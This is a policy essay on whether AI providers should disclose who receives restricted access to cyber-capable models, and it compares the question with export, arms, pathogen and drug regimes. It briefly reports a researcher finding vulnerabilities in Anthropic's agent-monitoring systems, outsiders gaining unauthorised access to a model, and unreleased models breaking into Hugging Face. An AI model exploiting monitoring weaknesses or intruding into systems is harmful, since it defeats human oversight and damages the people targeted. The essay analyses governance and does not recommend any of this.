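Published terms can do some good even without a strong regulator, because customers and researchers can sometimes act on them, which they cannot do with a confidential register. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts one case in which outside pressure worked. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it passed risky requests to a weaker model and told users when it did so, but it did not tell them when the request looked like distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Researchers objected to the silent downgrade, and Anthropic apologised and made it visible on 11 June. But Anthropic was selling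 Fable 5 to the public, and those customers could go elsewhere. A hospital group that has already been refused access has much less leverage.

Restrictions can last long enough for disclosure to help. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos after two months, but eight months later it still reserves the less restricted version for vetted organisations. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted American organisations, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site that summarises the company's announcement. Other restrictions may end before disclosure can help. OpenAI expected to widen access to GPT-5.6 within weeks, so a report due every six months might have missed that restriction entirely. But Mythos is closer to what disclosure would usually have to cover.

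In May, Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that access would stay scarce because providers fear misuse and copying, the US government wants control, and computing power is limited. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up computing power that someone else could have used, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. By the time everyone can use one model, access to the next is already restricted. A company that always gets access a few months after its rivals is at a permanent disadvantage, even if no single restriction lasts long.

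The third doubt concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro under a permissive licence, six days before news broke that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) observes that no access rule can restrict weights that are already public. If a free model can do the same work as Mythos, it hardly matters who is on Anthropic's list.

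In June the Stimson Center cited an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models were six to nine months behind the frontier. On that estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. In July, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Chinese open-weight models had significantly narrowed the gap in a few weeks, which makes the earlier date more plausible. RUSI also saw open models catching up on cybersecurity tests, but judged closed models still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw.

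The restricted models have improved too. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview with newer versions, so an open model that matched the April version would still be behind what vetted organisations use now. Even a short lead can be valuable, judging by the number of flaws Anthropic reported from Glasswing's first two months. If the gap did close, providers would have little reason to restrict their models, and a duty that applied only to restricted models would place almost no burden on them.

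### Wider access instead of disclosure

Some critics of restricted access would rather get the models to more people than find out who has them. The Stimson Center argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing software. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. Learning of a flaw doesn't make a hospital safer if it has nobody to install the repair. Leicht also wants better defences and more data centres, and suggests that US allies offer cheap energy for the data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models.

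Some AI safety researchers outside the companies want equal access, meaning the same models that a company's own staff use, soon after the staff get them. They argue that much AI safety work will happen outside the companies and will fall behind if insiders have much better tools. High prices, usage limits and safeguards that block legitimate research can hold outsiders back even if nobody refuses them access. A three-month delay matters little while models improve slowly, but it could matter a great deal once AI speeds up AI research.

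There is some evidence that outsiders with access find problems insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have reported them because it did not know about them.

The regional hospital group would benefit more from access to the model, or from help with repairs, than from any disclosure. If a government had the money or political support for only access or disclosure, the preparedness argument would favour access. But even with wider access, someone may still have to decide who goes first, because computing power is limited, and even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. As long as someone is making that decision, the arguments for disclosure based on accountability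 and fair competition still apply.

Disclosure could become an easy substitute for wider access if a provider published its criteria but admitted no more hospitals than before. But it could also help widen access. If providers had to report how many hospitals applied and how many they admitted, Congress would have a better idea of how much subsidised access to pay for.

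## The case against requiring disclosure, and how far its harms can be avoided

Opponents of a disclosure duty can argue that it would help attackers and impostors, reveal business secrets and embarrass governments. These objections mostly apply to publishing names, or to publishing too soon or in too much detail, so legislators can write a duty that avoids much of the harm. A more serious objection is that a provider might escape the duty by releasing a model too widely, admitting fewer partners or keeping the model for its own staff. That could happen even if only a regulator saw the disclosures.

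### Security

Someone who wants to steal access to a restricted model could use a list of recipients to choose whom to attack. The list would be most useful to a thief if it also gave each recipient's access tier.

Outsiders have already gained access to a restricted model without needing a published list of who had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it had access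 before CISA did, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

The contractor would probably not have appeared on a list of recipients. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. If Lindner is right, the number of people with access affects the risk of a leak more than whether outsiders know where those people work.

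Ordinary criminals don't seem to need a list either. Google's security researchers have warned that thieves hijack companies' AI accounts and can run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In October an attacker put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a tool for AI developers, and users downloaded the infected version about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they opened (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Criminals who steal logins in bulk could come across restricted models in the same way. A foreign intelligence agency that wanted one particular model would benefit more from a list, because it could concentrate on a few targets.

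The added danger also depends on who is on the list. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for Project Glasswing, including Cisco, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks. A thief would have thought of such companies anyway, and they have large security teams. A water utility with two security staff is a much less obvious target, and naming it could well put it at risk. This is a good reason to withhold the names of small recipients while they have access, but it doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret.

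A confidential register reduces the danger but does not remove it. A thief who broke into the register would get every name at once, although the thief could also try to steal the list that the provider has to keep.

A list of recipients could also expose organisations missing from it to attack. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes how hospitals, utilities and port authorities with weak defences have relied on "security through obscurity". Skilled human attackers were scarce and mostly chose other targets. If a provider named the 12 hospitals in a region that had its model, attackers might target the region's other hospitals first.

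Attackers who use a provider's list to find unprotected hospitals could easily guess wrong, since a hospital missing from it may have another provider's model or a well-protected supplier. They also have less need for the list if AI makes attacks cheap enough to try on every hospital. Publishing totals by sector carries a milder form of the same risk. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it acknowledged that its first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. That seems a sensible time to disclose such a gap, because Anthropic was beginning to close it.

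### Gaming

If a provider publishes exactly what it looks for in applicants, impostors can learn to fake those traits. OpenAI (2025) described a scam network that removed long dashes from its text, apparently because people online had been discussing them as a sign of AI writing. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described influence operations from Russia and Iran that used fake journalists and a front think tank. Such groups could presumably invent a security firm too.

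The dashes were a useful clue only while scammers did not know that people were looking for them. Providers have good reason to keep clues like this secret, including any pattern in payment records that prompts a closer review. They can more safely publish criteria that are hard to fake. Testing firms, for example, can show Anthropic accreditations or credits for finding flaws. An impostor who reads about these still has to obtain one. A credit is weaker evidence than it once was, though, because an impostor can now use AI to find flaws.

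Secret criteria also protect less than they seem to. Where refused applicants can reapply within days, as they can at Anthropic, a patient impostor could change one detail at a time and learn what gets approved. An honest hospital would be more likely to give up after the first refusal.

### Business secrets

If a provider had to publish a list of its customers, its rivals would learn whom to approach, and a bank's rivals would learn what its security team is using. Some organisations might refuse to join a programme that had to name them, for fear that their own customers would think their software was unsafe.

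At least one recipient does not seem to have needed much secrecy. Anthropic declined to name the new Glasswing members on 2 June, but Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) identified Goldman Sachs as one of the banks testing Mythos. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, discussed these models at a public event the same day and called for companies to share more of what they learned.

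Prices are more sensitive. Anthropic publishes its list prices, but disclosing a discount would reveal how much it wants a particular customer, and publishing prices has weakened competition in some markets. A regulator could confidentially check whether a provider's investors paid less than other recipients.

The names of those with access lose their commercial value fairly quickly. A rival would learn little in 2027 from a list of who was using Mythos Preview in April 2026. Publishing the names after a delay would answer much of this objection. A competitor that had already lost business could then find out why, though too late for the information to help it.

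### Diplomacy

Publishing a list of the governments with access would also show which governments lacked it, making it harder for a provider or the US government to refuse one ally quietly while admitting another. Some governments might demand access for prestige, and providers might admit them ahead of organisations that needed the model more.

But governments without access often complain in public. According to The Next Web (2026), the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption after the June shutdown and was told there was "zero chance". On 1 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also quotes Omran Sharaf, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, who wanted strategic partners to help set the controls instead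 of having them imposed.

Secrecy has also caused confusion about ENISA. The Financial Times reported that it had access to Mythos by 2 June. Later that month, The Next Web said both that ENISA had been in talks about access just before the shutdown and that it was one of the organisations the shutdown cut off. Anthropic may have promised access that never began. A short official statement could have cleared this up, and would hardly have embarrassed the EU, which was already publicly asking for the model.

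A provider could publish its rules for foreign governments and the number it had admitted from each region, and name only the governments that agreed to be named. It would have to combine regions with small totals, since a total of one for the Baltic states would make that government easy to identify. This approach would not work for an intelligence agency whose use of a model is itself secret. Such an agency should appear only in a confidential register.

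### The secret cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI had an unusually strong reason for secrecy. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing the methods now could also give attackers time to exploit the weaknesses.

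Anthropic publishes some such findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

The secrecy in December caused harm. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Two days later the NSA called for an immediate move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing private reports from AI companies. On the same day, the NSA and other agencies denied that there was any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin's price plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. *OpenAI,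 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people without information speculated, with some fearing that banks were days from being vulnerable.

When the companies commented, they said that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published and did not affect the new US standards. An attacker could do very little with either fact, so the companies could have said so three days earlier, unless officials asked them to wait. The companies were consulting the government on "what to disclose and when", and outsiders do not know who made the final decision.

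Even announcing that a weakness exists carries some risk, because researchers in other countries now know that there is something to find. The government evidently thought this risk worth taking to get organisations to replace their encryption sooner. In another case the risk might not be worth taking, and then even a total or a one-line public notice could reveal too much. A confidential report to an official with the right security clearance would still be possible.

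The companies could also disclose more about access without revealing any mathematics. They have "restricted access to these findings", but have not published how many people have access, whether any of those people work for customers or investors, or how the companies chose them. Six other technology companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the NSA's call, and the public does not know whether those six had been told more than it had. An early warning would have let a company protect its own systems first, and could have been worth a lot of money to anyone trading Bitcoin that week.

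A financial regulator could compare trading records with a confidential list of who knew and from what date. The companies could also commit to a date for reconsidering what they withhold. A natural time for a first review would be the first half of 2027, when they plan to finish replacing their own encryption, although many other organisations will take longer to replace theirs.

### How a provider might avoid the duty

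Suppose a provider has a new model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The provider can give it to 50 partners, give it to ten, keep it for its own staff or release it to everyone. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for what each choice is worth to the provider, taking into account revenue, risk and reputation. Complying with the disclosure duty costs $12 million wherever it applies.

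| Choice | No duty | Duty applies above 25 outside partners | Duty applies to any restricted release | Duty applies to any model this capable, even if only staff use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 partners | 100 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Ten partners | 95 | 95 | 83 | 83 |
| Staff only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 78 |
| Public release | 70 | 70 | 70 | 58 |
| **What the provider does** | **50 partners** | **Ten partners** | **Staff only** | **50 partners** |

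With no duty, the provider admits 50 partners. If a duty starts at 25 partners, the provider admits only 10 to avoid it. If legislators extend the duty to every restricted release, the provider keeps the model to itself. If the duty depends instead on what the model can do, every option, including keeping the model internal, costs $12 million more, so the provider again admits 50 partners.

The last trigger works this well only because the table assumes that compliance costs the same for every choice. In practice a public release would cost much less to report, since there are no recipients to list. A second provider that valued a public release at $97 million, and could report it for almost nothing, would choose it under all three triggers. Changing the trigger can't prevent that, but if compliance cost only $2 million, both providers would stay with 50 partners whatever the trigger.

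The burden on a provider depends mainly on what it has to reveal and to whom. It already has to know who its users are, which tier they have and when their access began, so sending this to a regulator should take little extra work. Publishing every name at once could drive customers away. This incentive problem would rule out disclosure altogether only if even a confidential filing were burdensome enough to change a provider's plans, which seems unlikely for a company that already vets applicants one by one.

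**Releasing too widely.** The choice between restricted and public release can be close. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had developed the safeguards it needed in that week or had settled for weaker ones. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies preparing to sell shares to the public. Those plans probably put far more pressure on their release decisions than a disclosure duty would. A provider that releases a dangerous model too soon also risks its reputation, and the government may shut the model down, as it did with Fable 5.

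A push towards wider release is sometimes welcome. Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000, requires a company that gives important financial information to selected analysts to give it to everyone. Companies could comply by telling everyone or by telling nobody. *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation* (Wang, 2007) found that public earnings forecasts became much more common after the rule. That was a good result because earnings forecasts are not dangerous. Wider release of an AI model would be a good result only if the provider had restricted the model for commercial reasons.

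**Admitting fewer partners.** If the provider has to do extra paperwork for each recipient, it will be tempted to drop the ones that bring in the least money, and a regional hospital group would be among the first to go. A fixed cost for the whole programme would not have this effect, nor would a filing that the provider's software could produce automatically. A smaller programme is not always worse, because fewer people could leak the model. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and a duty that shrank the programmes would delay their access.

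**Keeping the model in-house** is the most worrying response because outsiders may not know that the model exists. An unreleased model can still do harm. OpenAI had not released at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company admitted it could have reacted sooner. The December cryptography findings also came from unreleased models. A disclosure duty that excluded internal use would not have covered two of the year's most serious cases, and it would have given providers a reason to keep more models in-house.

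A disclosure duty that covers internal use needs a clear starting point. Companies test a model many times while training it, and a report on each version would be expensive and nearly useless. The duty could start when staff begin to use the model for real work, such as writing the company's code. A provider might then describe real work as testing, but that claim would be hard to maintain once hundreds of employees relied on the model every day.

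**Changing the label.** OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but give selected testers its strongest cyber capabilities first. A duty that applied only to models the public could not use would not have covered the testers' early access. To cover it, the duty would have to apply to each version and set of safeguards that a provider reserves for selected users.

Requiring providers to report any model that passes a threshold for dangerous capabilities gives them a reason to test less thoroughly, or to stop when a result is just below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses because they went looking for them. Legislators could base the requirement on the computing power used in training instead, as California does, since a provider cannot lower that figure by testing less. The requirement would then also cover some models that are not especially dangerous, which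 is another reason to keep the burden of complying small.

Some providers might break the rule if they expected to get away with it. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lost its first court case under Regulation Fair Disclosure. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) found that analysts' reports then became more informative, especially after private meetings with managers, which suggests that managers had gone back to telling selected analysts things the public did not know. The effect later faded. The researchers could detect this change because analysts publish their reports, whereas a company with undisclosed access to a restricted model may leave no public trace.

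## How disclosure works for arms, dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs

The regional hospital group that could not get Claude Mythos 5.2 already buys other dangerous products that the government controls, such as opioids for its pharmacies. Its suppliers report their opioid sales to a federal agency. The public can look up regional totals, but the agency normally keeps each pharmacy's figures confidential. Governments use similar arrangements for sensitive technology and deadly pathogens.

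All the regimes in the table are American except the British one.

| Goods | Who reports, to whom and when | What the public sees | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use exports | Exporters apply to the Commerce Department before shipping. The department reports some licences to Congress every year. | Rules, total applications, average waiting time | Exporters, buyers and terms |
| Large arms sales | The government notifies Congress before the sale | Buying country, equipment and maximum value | Classified details, and most information on smaller sales |
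| UK arms and dual-use exports | Exporters apply to the government, which publishes statistics every quarter | Licences granted and refused, by destination and type of goods | Exporters and end users |
| Dangerous pathogens | Laboratories register with federal agencies and report any theft, loss or release immediately | Rules and yearly totals | Names, locations and security measures |
| Controlled drugs | Manufacturers and distributors report sales to the Drug Enforcement Administration, at least quarterly | National quotas and regional sales | Each company's quota and each pharmacy's purchases |

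### Export licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use goods, including advanced chips. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the department must withhold applications, licences and its decisions on them from the public, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Without such a release, outsiders cannot find out who applied or who received a licence.

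The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes application totals in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. Officials also made 1,840 checks on buyers during the fiscal year, nearly all after the goods had shipped. The companies that restrict access to AI models publish nothing comparable about their applicants.

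But an agency can choose totals that make it look good. The same report compares more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The two periods differ greatly in length, and the comparison omits sensitive buyers not on the list. Over the following months, the bureau approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to Chinese companies.

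Courts have upheld the secrecy. In 1985 Richard Lessner asked the Commerce Department for the names of companies and individuals with licences to export to the Soviet Union. In *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), the Ninth Circuit held that the department could refuse, mainly because a rival could combine an exporter's name with public information to work out the exporter's commercial position. The court also described a compromise that Congress rejected in 1979, which would have released the country, goods and quantity six months after a licence was issued but kept names and prices secret.

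A later request, from a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, covered licence applications for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The department handed over totals for each country and withheld the details. The secrecy law had expired by then, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), with one judge dissenting, that Congress had meant the protection to continue.

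The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand any of the records. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this right to ask for documents on a suspected gap in the chip controls, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Because the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under its export powers, a committee could probably demand the records of that shutdown too.

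Publishing confidential records is harder because the full committee must first determine that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has done this at least three times. It has good reason to want the data because, as its *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* argues, export rules are only as strong as the licensing decisions officials make under them.

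The first release, in October 2021, covered about six months. Malay Mail (2021) reports that the department had approved licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and nearly $42 billion for suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC, though both companies were on the blacklist. The department complained that the figures were "an arbitrary snapshot in time" and could "mislead industry", according to Barnes Richardson (2021), a trade law firm. The complaint had some merit, because licences generally last four years and exporters don't fully use many of them, according to VnExpress. The next release showed that the bureau had denied only 8% of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies in early 2022, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023).

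The third release, on 19 November 2026, was the most detailed in the law's history, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved about 880,000. This time the release also named the buyers. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that the bureau approved all 150,000 chips requested for Tencent but only 75,000 of the 948,950 requested for Alibaba, about 8%.

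A check for favouritism in AI access would need evidence like the difference between Tencent and Alibaba, but that difference does not explain the decisions. Tencent may have asked for a number it expected officials to accept.

People also drew opposite conclusions from the release. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought that approving one chip in four showed the process was working. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, pointed to two firms in Nvidia's applications that he suspected were fronts for smugglers, even though the risk of diversion was rated low in every application. The records covered approvals rather than deliveries, and as of 11 May they listed the chips as "approved, not shipped".

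Exporters had feared this sort of publicity. AMD's shares fell 7.7% that day and Nvidia's 3.3%, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.2%. The release may have caused some of the difference, but both companies also faced new export restrictions that week.

In all three cases, the public got the data between six and eleven months after the period it covered. The U.S. Congress should now get some of it every year, because its *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the department to report to two committees the exporter, buyer, item, estimated value and decision for each relevant application, along with the results of checks on buyers. The secrecy rule still protects everything except the aggregate statistics. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) summarises the change for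 exporters. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) warned that if the report leaked, a lawsuit could not undo the damage to a company's reputation.

The law covers only buyers that are in countries under a US arms embargo and are also on the Commerce Department's Entity List or its list of military end users. Tencent and Alibaba are on a separate Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, but that list does not count under the law. The yearly report could therefore have left out the approvals that caused the controversy in November.

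### Arms sales

The US government keeps applications for arms export licences confidential too, under a provision summarised in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information*. But under the Arms Export Control Act, it must notify Congress of the largest sales, usually 30 days before going ahead, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other close allies. For those between governments, it also publishes a summary that lists the buying country, the equipment, the estimated maximum cost and usually the main contractors.

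So the recipient's name is public before the decision is final. Disclosure is easier to justify for arms than for most goods because the buyer is a foreign government, and selling it fighter aircraft is an act of foreign policy that other countries will notice anyway. The president can classify some details, or skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as the Trump administration did in 2019 for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan.

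Congress has never blocked an arms sale by passing a resolution against it. It passed several in 2019, but President Trump vetoed them. Members have had more influence before the formal notice, when officials consult the relevant committees in private and a senior member can hold up a sale.

The duty also depends on a sale's value. In 2024 the threshold for major equipment was $14 million for most countries. In August 2020 the State Department's inspector general reported that the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates below the thresholds since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total. Because the thresholds apply to each sale separately, sales that add up to a very large total can go unreported to Congress. The number of transfers does not prove that officials split up sales to avoid telling Congress, since armies buy a lot of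 spare parts.

The United Kingdom avoids that problem by publishing statistics on all its licences for individual exports, large or small. Every quarter the government reports how many licences it granted, refused and revoked for each destination, with the type of goods and their value. A reader can see, for example, that Britain licensed aircraft parts for a particular country and can compare the figure with earlier quarters, but the reports do not name the exporters or end users.

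The British totals also leave out the value of open licences, which let an exporter make unlimited shipments of specified goods and for which the government publishes no value. In 2020 the Campaign Against Arms Trade calculated from the accounts of BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, that the company had earned about £15 billion from Saudi Arabia between 2015 and 2019. The published licences for the period came to about £5 billion. Some of BAE's income was for services that may not have needed a licence, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the official total clearly left out a great deal. Totals for AI access could mislead in the same way if they counted a hospital with two users and a software company with thousands as one recipient each.

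### Dangerous pathogens

The US government calls pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants "select agents". Anthrax and African swine fever virus are examples. A laboratory must register before handling one, and its staff must pass a security check. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the scheme.

The rules for dangerous pathogens are public, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 73—Select Agents and Toxins*, but the register of laboratories is not. The U.S. Code requires a national database of registered laboratories, their locations and the agents they hold, and bars the agencies from releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. The same protection covers security measures and individual reports that an agent has been released. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for a list of banks that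 use an AI model, because the register would be extremely useful to a terrorist.

Congress gets a yearly report on thefts, losses and releases. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) cites two laws from 2002 that require it. The programme also publishes its own annual report. For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported:

- 230 registered organisations, of which 36% were academic and 17% commercial
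- 196 inspections, with no registrations suspended or revoked
- 8,902 people with active security approvals, and 18 denied access
- no thefts and nine reports of losses
- 273 reports of releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory

The programme also explains that eight of the nine reported losses were record-keeping errors and that the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth case. Without that explanation, readers might have thought nine dangerous samples had disappeared. The figure for people denied access is also useful, because a provider could publish the equivalent figure for a restricted AI model without identifying anyone.

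Officials have sometimes withheld information that seems harmless to release. In 2013 a member of the public asked the CDC how many laboratories operated at the highest level of containment. According to MuckRock's *Biological Safety Level Four Labs* (2013), the agency replied that six registered organisations had such laboratories but refused to say how many there were in total. The total seems unlikely to have helped a thief who already knew the number of organisations.

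Secrecy also protected the regulator from embarrassment. 13News Now reports that a USA Today Network investigation found serious breaches at more than 100 laboratories, whose names federal regulators kept secret. The newspaper then used freedom-of-information law to find out about the CDC's own laboratories. The agency admitted for the first time that its laboratories had faced action over serious violations six times since 2003, and that the programme had suspended one in Colorado in about 2007, according to CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016).

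Rutgers quotes its biosafety expert Richard Ebright, who saw "no security rationale" for hiding the names of suspended laboratories. That may be slightly too strong, because a laboratory that has just failed a security inspection could be a good target. But this reason for secrecy is much weaker nine years later. The CDC also had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding whether to reveal its own failures. Any agency that both used a restricted AI model and kept the register of users would have a similar conflict.

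### Controlled drugs

Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a national production quota for each of the most tightly controlled drugs with an accepted use, such as oxycodone. It publishes the proposed quota for comment, then publishes the final figure. It divides the final quota among manufacturers but does not publish their shares, which would reveal their production plans to competitors.

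Publishing the national quotas did not prevent the opioid crisis. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that opioid overdose deaths had risen by an average of 8% a year from 1999 to 2013. Between 2003 and 2013, the DEA allowed manufacturers to produce substantially more opioids. Anyone could read the rising quotas in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but a national figure does not show which towns are getting too many pills.

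The DEA had that information because manufacturers and distributors report their sales to its ARCOS database, which can trace a drug from the factory to a particular pharmacy. The DEA published totals for each state and for areas that share the first three digits of a postal code, but kept the figures for companies and pharmacies confidential.

The secrecy broke down after well over a thousand local governments and other plaintiffs sued the opioid industry. The DEA gave the plaintiffs the data for 2006 to 2014 under a court order that barred them from publishing it. *The Washington Post* and HD Media, which owns a newspaper in West Virginia, asked the counties for copies under state public-records laws. The DEA objected that publication would harm its investigations. The companies argued that it would expose confidential business information, an argument another appeals court had accepted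 in a 2015 case about similar data.

In July 2018 the trial judge refused to release the data. In June 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision by two votes to one. It held that neither the DEA nor the companies had shown a specific enough harm to outweigh the public's interest. By then the newest data was about five years old, which made both objections less convincing. The court left the DEA free to argue that releasing particular records would damage particular investigations.

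Figures on opioid shipments from 2006 to 2012 became public only in July 2019. Companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in those seven years, and six companies had distributed three-quarters of them. The small city of Norton, Virginia, received 306 pills per resident per year. A West Virginia newspaper had earlier found, from records it fought to obtain, that distributors sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills over two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people.

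Neither a state total nor a list of pharmacies without quantities would have shown how many pills the pharmacy in Kermit was buying. The DEA could see both the pharmacy's name and the quantity but did not act in time. Each distributor saw only its own sales, so it could not tell how many pills a customer was buying from others.

Congress partly fixed this in 2018. The DEA must now let manufacturers and distributors see how many suppliers each pharmacy has and the total quantity of opioids it receives. The DEA does not have to name the other suppliers. This is a useful alternative to full publication and to a completely closed register, because the information goes to the companies that can refuse a pharmacy's next order.

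The DEA is more open about refusals. If it proposes to deny a hospital's registration to handle controlled drugs, it must give reasons and offer a hearing. It publishes its final decisions in these cases, including names. Exporters also get reasons for a proposed denial and can appeal within the Commerce Department, although the export law exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review.

### Public totals and a confidential register

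In export licensing, pathogen control and drug control, the rules and totals are public but the register is confidential. British arms licensing is similar, though its totals are more detailed. Large US arms sales are the main exception, since the public learns who the buyer is.

The totals were rarely enough to reveal a serious problem. The public learned of the pharmacy in Kermit, the CDC's suspended laboratory and the chips approved for Tencent only after someone obtained confidential government records. A confidential register is therefore of limited use if the agency that keeps it is slow, shares the blame or agrees with the decisions. In the export case, a congressional committee could overrule the department, but journalists had to go to court for the opioid data.

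These examples probably make secrecy look worse than it is, because reporters write about scandals hidden in secret registers, but nobody can count the thefts prevented because thieves didn't know where to go. Secrecy may explain why no thefts from pathogen laboratories were reported in 2024, but locks, inspections and staff checks could explain it just as well.

### Where AI access differs

A provider can revoke access to a model at once, which nobody can do with a shipment of pills or a stolen virus. Anthropic did so in June, when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Being able to revoke access makes it easier to correct a mistake in choosing a recipient, and to limit the harm if revealing a recipient's name leads thieves to steal its login. But revoking access does not take back what a recipient has already learned or made, such as a working attack written with the model.

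Yearly reports are also less informative when access can be revoked quickly. A laboratory's registration normally lasts for years, but a hospital could gain and lose access to a model between two reports without appearing in either.

Access to a model can also spread in a way that physical goods can't, because a thousand employees can use the same model and a security vendor can build it into a product for thousands of customers. Inspectors can compare a laboratory's samples with its records, and the DEA can compare a manufacturer's reported sales with a distributor's reported purchases, but regulators would have nothing similar to count when checking a list of organisations with access to a model.

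Unlike drug companies, AI providers can log every use of their product, because the model runs on servers they control. The DEA can track a pill only until shortly after it reaches the pharmacy. Providers' logs could record use much better than any register of names. But they would also contain recipients' secrets, such as unrepaired flaws in their software, and an outside inspector would usually have to rely on the provider for a complete copy.

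The largest difference from these systems is that a private company can grant access to an AI model without anyone needing a licence. The Commerce Department has a register of exports because exporters must apply to it, and Congress could publish the chip approvals because the department had the records. When Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, no agency had to approve them or keep a list. A congressional committee could have subpoenaed Anthropic's records, but it had no standing right to them, as it does for export licences. A hospital that was refused access had no right to reasons or a hearing, although it would have had both if the DEA had proposed to deny its registration to handle morphine.

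## How disclosure works where scarce goods are rationed

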